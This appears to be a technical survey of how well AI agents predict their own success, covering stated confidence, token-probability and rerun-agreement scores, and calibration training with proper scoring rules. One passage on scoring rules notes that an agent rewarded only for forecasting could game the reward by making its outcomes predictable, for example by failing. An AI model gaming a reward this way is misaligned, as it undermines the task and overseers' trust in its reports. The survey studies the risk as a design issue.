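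The model probably looked more overconfident because it chose the problems itself. If forecasts contain random errors, a list of problems with forecasts above 50% will include many whose chances the model happened to overrate. An examiner who chose the problems might have found a smaller gap between forecasts and results. But an agent that searches for promising work selects tasks the same way, so a user who lets it choose its own tasks should expect the larger gap. The model may also have looked less overconfident because it had extra time. The forecasts were for one or two sessions, but the campaign ran for almost three weeks, so the success rate within the forecast limit may have been even lower.

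*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) tested models on more ordinary tasks, which involved configuring systems, repairing code and processing data from the command line. It compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two small ones. Each model forecast its chances five times per task from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the five forecasts. They then ran up to 32 attempts per task, which measures the success probability far more precisely than the single attempts in most other studies.

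| Model | Easier set: forecast | Easier set: success | Harder set: forecast | Harder set: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

GLM-5.2 was much less overconfident than the small models. On the second, harder set, the average forecasts of all three fell by roughly 80% to 90% as much as their success rates. Their errors were therefore mostly consistent overestimation, which rescaling corrects.

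Individual forecasts could still be badly wrong. On one task involving login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have got by forecasting its overall success rate every time. Suvarna and colleagues don't report an AUROC for these forecasts, so it isn't clear how well the models ranked the tasks.

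In preliminary experiments for *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs and then, once the work was finished, guess their score from 0 to 100 on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, usually guessed more than 10 points too low, but its accuracy on these tasks was 96.8%, which left little room to guess too high. On a rare failure, rebuilding the PHP language, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed about 70%, but scored 7% and 14.5% respectively.

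*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026) tested ten models as reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it accepted 77% of wrong work and rejected 8% of correct work. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, accepting 40% of wrong work and rejecting 58% of correct work. For a reviewer that only accepts or rejects, AUROC is the average of the share of correct work it accepts and the share of wrong work it rejects. That gives 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for GPT-6 Astra, about the same as the ordinary reviews by the older models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The two sets of tasks differ, so the similar scores don't rule out improvement in reviewing. But even the newest models can be poor judges of finished work.

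### Are people any better?

People also tend to overestimate their chances, but the researchers in these studies did not ask programmers to predict their success on the same long tasks and then attempt them. Barkan and colleagues note that this comparison would cost far more than one on trivia.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on shorter tasks. In one, 502 people and two chatbots picked the winners of American football games in the 2023–24 season, then estimated how many picks would be right. The people expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6%. ChatGPT-3.5 expected 67.1% and got 66.4%, while Google's Bard expected 65.7% and got 56.7%. These chatbots are very old, and picking winners doesn't require a long sequence of actions. Still, the result shows that people and models aren't always overconfident.

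In other comparisons, including a drawing game, people and chatbots were both overconfident beforehand, but only the people adjusted their expectations after trying the task, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. Cash gives the example of people who expect 18 correct answers, get 15, and then estimate that they got 16. The chatbots' failure to adjust resembles that of the Sonnet models, which grew more confident while working on issues they would fail to fix.

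Like people, models are also overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on several sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but nearly all the models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. In another test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die. They gave themselves a 34% chance of being within one year, but the true chance was 10%.

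A model can underestimate its chances on easy tasks and overestimate them on hard ones simply because its confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Suppose its forecast is always halfway between 60% and the true chance. It would then forecast 75% for a task with a 90% chance and 35% for a task with a 10% chance. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence of three older models responded even less to difficulty than people's does.

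The hard-easy effect makes it difficult to compare overconfidence between models tested on different tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident by 51 points on unsolved conjectures and GLM-5.2 by 13 points on routine computer work, so the gap doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is better at predicting its own success.

Agents usually overestimate how long a task will take, whereas people tend to underestimate, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly overestimated. In an earlier test, GPT-5.5 estimated an average of 72 minutes for programming tasks that took it 17.5 minutes.

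## How well do token probabilities and repeated samples predict success?

Researchers can also forecast a model's success without asking it, by using the probabilities it assigned to its own words or by comparing several runs of the same task. They developed most of these measures for single questions, where a model that hasn't learned a fact tends to spread its probability over several answers. An agent's task has many turns, so researchers also need a rule for combining the turns into one score.

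### Scores from token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ given the tokens before it, a text of $L$ tokens has the sequence probability and length-normalised probability

$$\text{SP}=\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_j,\qquad \text{LNSP}=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_j\Big)^{1/L}$$

Suppose an airline agent writes a tool call of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The sequence probability is their product, 0.36, the chance that the model would write exactly this call if it sampled again. The length-normalised probability is their geometric mean, 0.71. Normalising matters because long texts nearly always have a low sequence probability. A call of 100 tokens at 0.99 each has a sequence probability of only 0.37.

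Token entropy also takes the alternatives into account. At each position $j$, one takes the $K$ most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities $p_{j,k}$ to add up to 1, and computes

$$H_j=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{j,k}\log_2 p_{j,k}$$

The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and $\log_2 K$ if all $K$ are equally likely. To get a confidence score between 0 and 1, Bouchard and Chauhan divide the average entropy by $\log_2 K$ and subtract the result from 1. They use $K=5$. With $K=2$, the three tokens in the example have entropies of 0.47, 0.72 and 1, which average 0.73, so the confidence is 0.27.

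All three scores measure how predictable the wording is, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" divide the probability between them even though they are the same answer. Semantic entropy corrects for this by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups. Lin and colleagues point out that actions are harder to group than sentences. Different database queries may return the same result, and repeating a query may return a different result if the database has changed.

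### Scores from repeated runs

Agreement scores need no token probabilities. Suppose the airline agent handles one request, and then three reruns start from the same prompt:

| Run | Actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Message customer, find booking, check fare rules, change flight | Flight changed |
| Rerun 1 | The same four | Same change |
| Rerun 2 | Message customer, find booking, check fare rules | Request refused |
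| Rerun 3 | Message customer, find booking, change flight | Same change |

First-action agreement is the share of reruns that begin with the same type of action, here 3 out of 3. Action-set agreement compares the set of action types in the original run, $S$, with the set in each rerun, $S_j$:

$$\frac13\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{|S\cap S_j|}{|S\cup S_j|}=\frac13\Big(1+\frac34+\frac34\Big)=0.83$$

Outcome agreement is the share of reruns that end in the same result as the original, here 2 out of 3. Bouchard and Chauhan have a second language model read both transcripts and judge whether the results match. On 1,365 pairs of runs with a known answer, 88% of the pairs the judge called equivalent were equivalent, and it correctly identified 93% of the equivalent pairs.

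An agreement score doesn't depend on whether the customer wanted this flight changed. If all four runs changed the wrong flight, outcome agreement would be 1.

### Being certain and being right

The chance of success from a state $s$ depends on two things, how likely the agent is to choose each action $a$ and how likely each action is to lead to success:

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\Pr(\text{success}\mid s,a)$$

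Entropy depends only on $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability that the agent picks each action, and not on whether the action works. An agent that picks evenly between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, even if both actions work 90% of the time. An agent that always picks the same action has an entropy of 0, even if that action works only 10% of the time. A high uncertainty score at a step may mean that the agent doesn't know what to do or that several actions are valid. Oh and colleagues list distinguishing these cases as an open problem.

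Agents often choose the same action across repeated samples and still fail the task. Bouchard and Chauhan sampled the next action five more times at each of 647 decision points in 50 airline runs by gpt-4o-mini. On average, 92% of the samples named the same action as the original run, but the agent had completed only 12 of the 50 tasks. Average agreement predicted which tasks it completed with an AUROC of 0.59.

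Agreement between whole runs has a similar weakness, because agents can fail the same way repeatedly. In the customer-service tasks, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 40% of pairs where both failed, and 22% of pairs where one succeeded and one failed. These averages show roughly when outcome agreement should work:

| Chance of success on the task | Expected agreement if the original succeeded | Expected agreement if it failed |
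|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.38 |

When an agent's success rate is below about 20%, a successful run tends to differ from the others, so agreement between runs can predict failure rather than success. With gpt-4o-mini on telecom tasks, where it succeeded 11% of the time, outcome agreement had an AUROC of 0.34, which is worse than chance. Qwen2.5-7B was equally unsuccessful on the same tasks, but outcome agreement still helped to identify its failures.

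### Five models on four datasets

Bouchard and Chauhan published the broadest comparison of these scores in August 2026. They tested five models (gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3) on four datasets. One was the multi-turn part of BFCL-v4, with 200 tool-use tasks. The other three came from τ²-bench, where the agent serves simulated customers of an airline (50 tasks), a retailer (114) and a telecom company (114). The models' success rates ranged from 5% to 80%, depending on the dataset. Each model attempted each task once with random sampling turned off, and the scores were used to predict the result of that run. The agreement scores came from three more runs with sampling turned on.

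They also tested self-review, in which the model read the transcript after its last action and judged whether it had completed the task. One score was the probability the model gave to the word "TRUE", and the other was a confidence figure it wrote out.

The token scores were the least reliable. Bouchard and Chauhan computed sequence probability, length-normalised sequence probability and entropy for each turn, using only the tokens of the action and not the reasoning before it. They then combined the turn scores by taking the average, the lowest, the first or the last. The three scores and four ways of combining them, applied to 20 pairs of model and dataset, give 240 AUROC figures, 91 of them below 0.5.

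Guessing would put about 120 of the 240 figures below 0.5, so the token scores contain some signal. But for 21 figures, the whole 95% interval is below 0.5, compared with about six expected from guessing. In those 21 cases, 15 of them from the telecom tasks, the agent was reliably more certain on the runs it failed than on those where it succeeded.

The rule for combining scores across turns can matter more than the choice of score. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, sequence probability averaged over turns had an AUROC of 0.725, the highest for any of these token scores on τ²-bench. Sequence probability from the first turn alone had an AUROC of 0.228. Reversing a score that ranks runs backwards this strongly would make it useful, but one needs recorded outcomes to know that it should be reversed. More elaborate rules did no better. Several that gave more weight to some steps, such as those where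 the conversation had drifted from the task, had an average AUROC of at most 0.43 on τ²-bench.

The fairest comparison fixes one score and one rule in advance and averages over all 15 pairs of model and τ²-bench dataset:

| Score | When it is available | Extra work | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token scores, first turn | Before the first action takes effect | None | 0.51–0.53 |
| First-action agreement | Before the first action takes effect | Three more first turns | 0.54 |
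| Sequence probability, last turn | End of the run | None | 0.53 |
| Self-review, probability of "TRUE" | End of the run | One more model call | 0.59 |
| Action-set agreement | After three more runs | Three runs | 0.64 |
| Outcome agreement | After three more runs | Three runs and a judge | 0.68 |

Comparing whole runs worked best, and the number of reruns mattered. Outcome agreement averaged 0.63 with a single rerun, and several of the curves were still rising at three reruns. The highest agreement score was 0.87, for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, where the better of the two self-review scores was only 0.43. Of the five models, only Qwen3.5-9B had an advantage of agreement over self-review on airline tasks that was clearly larger than chance. With so few tasks, most differences between individual scores could be due to chance.

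Self-review did better on BFCL-v4 than on airline tasks. The probability of "TRUE" had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models on BFCL-v4, compared with 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks. Token entropy also had its best results on BFCL-v4, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 for three of the models.

On τ²-bench, the number of turns in a run predicts success almost as well as outcome agreement does, and counting turns requires no reruns, judge or token probabilities. Failed runs tend to be longer, and ranking runs from fewest to most turns gives an average AUROC of 0.66. Bouchard and Chauhan report turn counts alongside the other scores but don't combine them, so we don't know how much outcome agreement would add to a prediction based on run length.

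### What is available before the first action

An agent can use only the measures in the top two rows of the table to decide whether to decline a task. The first-turn token score is available once the model has written its first action, before that action is executed. First-action agreement requires a few more samples of that turn, which takes little compute compared with running the whole task.

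Token probabilities and repeated samples both predicted success about as well as guessing on τ²-bench. The agent's first action is usually a message to the customer, and first-action agreement compares only the type of action, so nearly all the samples agree on both easy and hard tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the agreement score was the same for every task, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. The first-turn token scores measure how predictable the opening message is, which has little to do with whether the agent can solve the customer's problem later.

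On BFCL-v4, first-turn token scores had an average AUROC of 0.59. First-action agreement reached 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b, but that model succeeded on only 10 of the 200 tasks, so the interval is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.9. Kaddour and colleagues asked models directly for forecasts and got AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, though on different models and harder tasks.

If an agent can rehearse a task in a sandbox, it can use agreement between whole runs to predict its success before acting. But if the sandbox can also check whether a rehearsal succeeded, counting the successes makes more sense, and this worked well on LiveClawBench. Agreement is more useful when nobody can check the result of a rehearsal, as with a request to make a report clearer.

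### Uncertainty that falls during a task

Oh and colleagues argue that the usual ways of combining turns are wrong for agents, because an agent can reduce its uncertainty by asking a question or looking something up. Their formula for the total uncertainty $U$ of a run adds up the uncertainty of every action $A_i$ and every observation $O_i$, such as a customer's reply:

$$U(\text{run})=U(\text{task and first request})+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[U(A_i\mid\text{history})+U(O_i\mid\text{history},A_i)\big]$$

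No term can be negative, so the total never falls as the run gets longer, even when the agent is learning what it needs to know. Suppose a customer wants one of four flights, each equally likely, and hasn't said which. These are three ways to handle the request:

| What the agent does | Uncertainty of actions | Uncertainty of reply | Total | Chance of booking the right flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
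| Books one at random | 2 bits | – | 2 bits | 25% |
| Always books the cheapest | 0 | – | 0 | 25% |
| Asks, then books | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

The total uncertainty is the same for the agent that guesses and the agent that asks. It is lowest for the agent that books the cheapest flight without asking, even though that agent is wrong three times out of four. Counting only the uncertainty of actions distinguishes guessing from asking, but not asking from always booking the cheapest flight.

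Oh and colleagues tested whether simple averages of action uncertainty predict failure, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Averaged over the run, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.65, entropy 0.47 to 0.66, and stated confidence 0.52 to 0.69. The figures for Kimi-K2.5 on telecom mean little, because it failed only 3.5% of those tasks.

In their plots of telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. A fall in uncertainty can therefore mean that the agent has found the right answer or settled on a wrong one.

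As a remedy, they propose modeling actions that gather information separately from actions that commit the agent to something. This is hard to test because it requires knowing which turns were mistakes, and only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks they surveyed evaluate every turn. The agent's observations are also difficult to model. When they used the agent's own model to estimate how surprising a customer's messages were, the estimates differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages.

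### Ignorance and ambiguity

Statisticians traditionally divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data would reduce it. More data can't remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the problem itself, like the outcome of a fair coin toss. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that this division doesn't work for language-model agents.

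Kirchhof and colleagues argue, in part, that researchers define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways. Suppose a model has determined that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if it depends on how many possibilities remain. Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are also hard to separate. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

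The other part concerns conversation. Before the airline agent asks which flight the customer wants, its uncertainty looks aleatoric because the request doesn't include that information. But the agent can ask, which makes the uncertainty epistemic unless the customer doesn't know either. Because the label depends on what the agent can still do, Kirchhof and colleagues want researchers to study missing information in requests, how agents choose follow-up questions, and how agents explain in words what they are unsure about. They accept that a number is better when a program has to compare it with a threshold, as it does when an agent automatically accepts or declines tasks.

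Ignorance and ambiguity can both make an agent fail, so it can estimate its probability of success without distinguishing them. But it needs to distinguish them to decide what to do after a low forecast. The agent should ask the customer about an ambiguous request, but decline if it lacks a skill, because asking won't help. None of the scores in this section separates the two cases.

### Step scores in longer runs

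Lin and colleagues classified 120 papers by the source of uncertainty, the method of estimating it and the stage of the agent's work. Methods based on repeated samples appear at all six stages they list, from planning to coordination between agents. Token probabilities require less computation, but they appear at only one stage, in a single paper on multi-step reasoning.

They also explain why good scores for single steps can give a poor forecast for a whole run. With a 99% chance of success at each of 50 independent steps, the run succeeds 61% of the time. With 98%, it succeeds 36% of the time, so an error of one percentage point per step is enough to ruin the forecast. As in the coin-flip example, steps may also depend on one another. If two steps have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their results have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

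$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 0.81 if they are independent and 0.855 if their correlation is 0.5. Multiplying the step probabilities therefore underestimates success when steps tend to succeed or fail together.

The experiments used four models and runs of up to 50 steps. In ALFWorld, a household game played in text, steps were positively related for both models tested. After the first few steps, the product underestimated the chance that no step had failed so far. On chains of questions, steps were positively related in only one of four conditions. On these chains, the models' overconfidence at each step mattered more, and the product of their stated confidences was too high.

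Lin and colleagues also propose measuring calibration separately at several points along a run, using only the runs that reach each point. Pooling all the points hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. This result and the turn counts on τ²-bench suggest that any score taken during or after a run should have to beat a simple step count.

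### The case for scores without outcomes

The main advantage of these measures is that they don't require a record of past successes and failures. A company that gives its agent a new kind of task can't yet train a predictor, but it can compute a token score from a single run or run the task several times and compare the results.

Some uses don't require calibrated probabilities. A team that can check only one run in ten can pick those with the lowest agreement between samples, without deciding what level of agreement is acceptable. If the system already makes several attempts and submits the best one, measuring agreement requires no extra runs.

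Agreement scores also work with models whose providers don't reveal token probabilities. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, repeatedly asked web agents for their intention, next action and expected result at each step. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave no access to token probabilities, a predictor based on the consistency of these answers detected runs that had gone off track with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.75, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for stated confidence. This shows that agreement between samples contains useful information, but Pan and colleagues fitted their predictor to labelled runs, so it isn't an open-loop measure and the result doesn't show that agreement can be used without labels.

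Developers need recorded outcomes to choose which score to use, even though they can compute the scores without them. Using gpt-4o-mini, Bouchard and Chauhan scored each run by the length-normalised probability of its least certain turn and declined the lowest-scoring runs. On a scale where 0 is declining at random and 1 is declining only failures, this rule achieved 0.44 on retail tasks and −0.28 on telecom tasks. Without recorded outcomes, a developer couldn't have known that it would do better than chance on retail and worse on telecom.

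Outcome agreement is a safer default because it did better on average and doesn't need a rule for combining turns. But it becomes unreliable when success is rare, and an agent's success rate is most likely to fall below 20% on a new and difficult kind of task.

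## Can training on outcomes improve an agent's stated confidence?

Untrained agents usually overstate their chances of success. Rescaling their stated probabilities corrects the overall level but doesn't change how the agents rank tasks by likelihood of success. Reinforcement learning could improve both the level and the ranking, because it changes which probability the agent states for each task. During training, the agent states a probability, attempts the task, and gets a reward that depends on how well the probability fits the result.

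### Why an honest forecast earns the most

This works only if the agent earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The Brier score is proper, and as a reward it becomes $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is

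$$p\big[1-(1-c)^2\big]+(1-p)\big[1-c^2\big]=1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c=p$. An agent with a 30% chance of success scores 0.79 on average if it states 30%, 0.70 if it states 0%, and 0.54 if it states 80%.

A similar rule can lack this property. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between $c$ and $Y$, rather than the squared difference. With a 30% chance of success, the average reward is $0.7-0.4c$, so the agent does best by stating 0%. The same is true for any chance below one half, while for any chance above one half it does best by stating 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that some recent training methods use rewards that aren't proper, including one based on such a difference.

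### Training on single answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to answer a question and then state its confidence in the answer. Their method, RLCR, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score:

$$R=Y-(c-Y)^2$$

With the Brier score, an honest forecast for an answer that has probability $p$ of being correct earns an average reward of $p^2$. The model therefore has no incentive to give answers that are certainly wrong with a confidence of 0, even though it can forecast those perfectly, because answers that are more likely to be correct earn more on average. This isn't true of every proper rule. With the logarithmic score, an honest forecast for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

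Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar sets:

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: ECE | Unfamiliar sets: AUROC |
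|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy. On the unfamiliar sets, the model's confidence ranked its answers nearly as well as on HotpotQA, but its ECE was seven times as high, so the ranking carried over better than the calibration. In a separate experiment on maths problems, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward alone.

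### From one answer to a whole episode

A model trained this way judges an answer it has already written, but in *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), the model states its confidence first. It then answers each question several times, and the reward for its stated confidence is the negative squared difference between that confidence and the success rate across all the answers. The model still does best by stating its true chance of success, and the success rate across several answers is a less noisy target than a single result.

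Hathidara extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. At each step, the agent writes an action and, on the next line, a number from 0 to 100 estimating the chance that the whole episode will succeed. The target doesn't depend on whether the action was good, since a long task can usually be solved in several ways.

The training algorithm is GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Every step inherits the result $Y$ of its attempt. In live training, the algorithm makes each step's output more or less likely in proportion to

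$$A=(Y-\bar Y)+(r-\bar r),\qquad r=1-(c-Y)^2+0.2\,e+0.1\,\varphi(c)$$

Here $\bar Y$ and $\bar r$ are averages over the group, and $e$ is 1 if the agent wrote its confidence in the right format. The last term, $\varphi(c)=4c(1-c)$, keeps the agent's stated confidence away from 0 and 100.

If all six attempts at a task fail, the first bracket is zero for every step, so the agent learns nothing about how to act. But the Brier term gives 0.96 to a step with a stated confidence of 0.2 and only 0.36 to a step with 0.8, so training makes the agent more likely to state low confidence at every step of this task, including the first.

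*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns against rewarding an agent's behaviour with a forecasting score alone. The agent could then change which situations it gets into, and its score might improve because its outcomes became easier to predict, as they would if it always failed. Hathidara's formula reduces this danger by also rewarding success, as RLCR does.

With the term $\varphi$, the reward is no longer proper. Setting the derivative of the average reward to zero shows that an agent maximizes it by stating a confidence of $(p+0.2)/1.4$ instead of $p$. An agent with a 5% chance of success would get the highest average reward by stating 18%.

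### Recorded runs and the comparison with token entropy

Hathidara first trained the model on recordings of the untrained agent, one run per game, in ALFWorld (a household game), WebShop (an online store) and TextWorld (a set of text adventures). At each recorded step, the model wrote eight versions of the next action and confidence figure, but it never carried out the actions. Half of the reward was for copying the recorded action, and the rest was for the format and the Brier score.

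AUROC here compares steps from successful runs with steps from failed ones. The untrained model's stated confidence was close to guessing, while its token entropy, with low entropy counted as confidence, was a good predictor. After training, the order reversed:

| Score | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Token entropy before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
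| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Token entropy after training | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |
| Step number and output length after training | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |

Much of the gap on WebShop, 0.850 to 0.430, arose because training made the entropy score a worse predictor. On ALFWorld, average entropy fell to about a sixth of its earlier value as the model became nearly certain of every action. Training also rewarded the model for copying actions from failed runs, which probably made it more certain of actions that had led to failure. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect in ordinary GRPO training, after which models often assign higher probability to their wrong answers than to their correct ones.

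A fairer comparison is between trained confidence and the entropy of the untrained model. Trained confidence is ahead by 0.055 on TextWorld and 0.044 on WebShop, but behind by 0.060 on ALFWorld. The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successful steps, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

A more serious problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that a formula using only the step number and output length did better than trained confidence on two of the three environments. This happens because failed runs last longer, as they did on τ²-bench. If a successful run takes 10 steps and a failed one takes 30, a score that falls by one with each step has an AUROC of 0.83.

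Hathidara then removed the part of each score that step number and length could predict. Trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.626 on ALFWorld, 0.677 on TextWorld and 0.811 on WebShop, while untrained confidence dropped to between 0.479 and 0.534. Training therefore added information beyond step number and length. But the untrained model's entropy had AUROCs of 0.707, 0.586 and 0.810 after the same correction, so it did better than trained confidence on ALFWorld, worse on TextWorld and about the same on WebShop.

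The form of the calibration reward made little difference to AUROC on WebShop. Training with six forms, including the improper one without squaring, gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping intervals. Without a calibration reward, AUROC was 0.559. AUROC depends only on how the stated confidences are ranked, so these results don't show that the improper rule gives honest probabilities.

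### Ranking tasks, ranking attempts and counting steps

In live training, the agent learned from its own episodes in ALFWorld. The training ran for 120 rounds, with six attempts at each of four tasks per round, for a total of 2,880 episodes. It took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

Several attempts at the same task make it possible to separate three reasons why a confidence figure might rank steps correctly. The task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the step may come early in an episode. Hathidara computes four versions of AUROC:

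- The pooled version compares any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one, so all three reasons count.
- The between-task version replaces every figure with the average for its task, which leaves only the difficulty of the task.
- The within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes difficulty.
- The depth-matched version also requires the two steps to have the same number, so only the progress of the attempt is left.

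Over all steps, simple step counting again did better than the trained agents' confidence, with a pooled AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 compared with 0.74 to 0.80. Over the first three steps, step counting fell to 0.50 because nearly every attempt lasts at least three steps. Any result above 0.50 there can't come from episode length.

### What the agent knows at the first step

Confidence stated at the first step is the closest to a forecast made before acting, because the agent has written its first action but the game hasn't responded. Hathidara trained four versions with calibration rewards and one with a reward for format alone. The "balanced" versions give successes and failures equal weight in the Brier term, and the "dispersion" versions replace $\varphi$ with a reward for confidence figures that differ from the group's average.

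| Training | Pooled, first step | Within-task, first step | Between-task, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 0.529 | 0.825 |
| Format only | 0.568 | 0.507 | 0.858 |
| Brier with $\varphi$ | 0.642 | 0.500 | 0.862 |
| Balanced Brier with $\varphi$ | 0.697 | 0.592 | 0.856 |
| Brier with dispersion | 0.700 | 0.602 | 0.897 |
| Balanced Brier with dispersion | 0.670 | 0.450 | 0.848 |

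Training on outcomes raised pooled AUROC at the first step from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, while the format reward alone had almost no effect. The agent had learned which tasks it was likely to fail. Its ability to tell which attempts at the same task would fail was still consistent with guessing, as expected before the game has responded.

The untrained agent could already rank tasks by how likely it was to succeed, but only after seeing how the game responded. In a separate check where it always chose its most likely output, it stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. Its between-task AUROC of 0.825 over the first three steps must therefore come mostly from the second and third. Training let the agent rank tasks earlier but didn't clearly improve the ranking, since only Brier with dispersion had a between-task gain larger than chance would explain.

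The practical benefit of training depends on how the agent uses its stated confidence. With training, the success rate among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But training doesn't help if the agent attempts only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps. The agent then succeeds 35% to 36% of the time with training and 36% without.

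Each live version was trained only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary across runs. No version passed the main test, which Hathidara had set in advance and which required within-task AUROC over the first three steps to improve.

In TextWorld, that within-task figure rose by 0.07, but the trained agent ended at 0.51, no better than guessing. An agent trained only on format reached 0.52. In ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter model's pooled AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, a gain that could be due to chance. Live training on WebShop was inconclusive because the agents succeeded in less than 2% of episodes.

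### Why most of the fall in ECE is learning the base rate

Live training lowered ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. An agent could achieve most of this drop by lowering its confidence on every task, without learning to tell tasks apart. Before training, the agent's average confidence was 47.5%, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful episodes. Training lowered its average confidence to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have an ECE near zero.

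The agent succeeded in 20% of episodes, but only 5.7% of steps came from successful episodes because failed episodes contributed more steps each. If every failure lasted the full 30 steps, successes would have to average about seven steps to give that share.

The Brier scores support this explanation. Over all steps, the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. Between 4.6% and 5.7% of their steps belonged to successes, and a constant forecast at each agent's rate would score in the same range. In the first three steps, where about a fifth of steps belonged to successes, the trained agents scored roughly 3% to 12% better than a constant forecast would.

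The term $\varphi$ seems to have kept stated confidence high. The two versions that used it had an average confidence of 16% and an ECE of 0.11, while the two that replaced it had about 8% and 0.05. If the average chance of success is 5.7%, the formula for the best confidence to state with $\varphi$ gives an average of 18%.

### Agents that use tools

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained agents that search for information or run code and then state their confidence in the final answer. Before training the agents' stated confidence, they tested how tools affect it, using questions that a small model got wrong with and without tools. Web search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, average confidence rose from 88% without tools to 90% with search, and to 95% after reinforcement learning for search. On competition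 maths, running code lowered confidence from 97% to between 87% and 92%.

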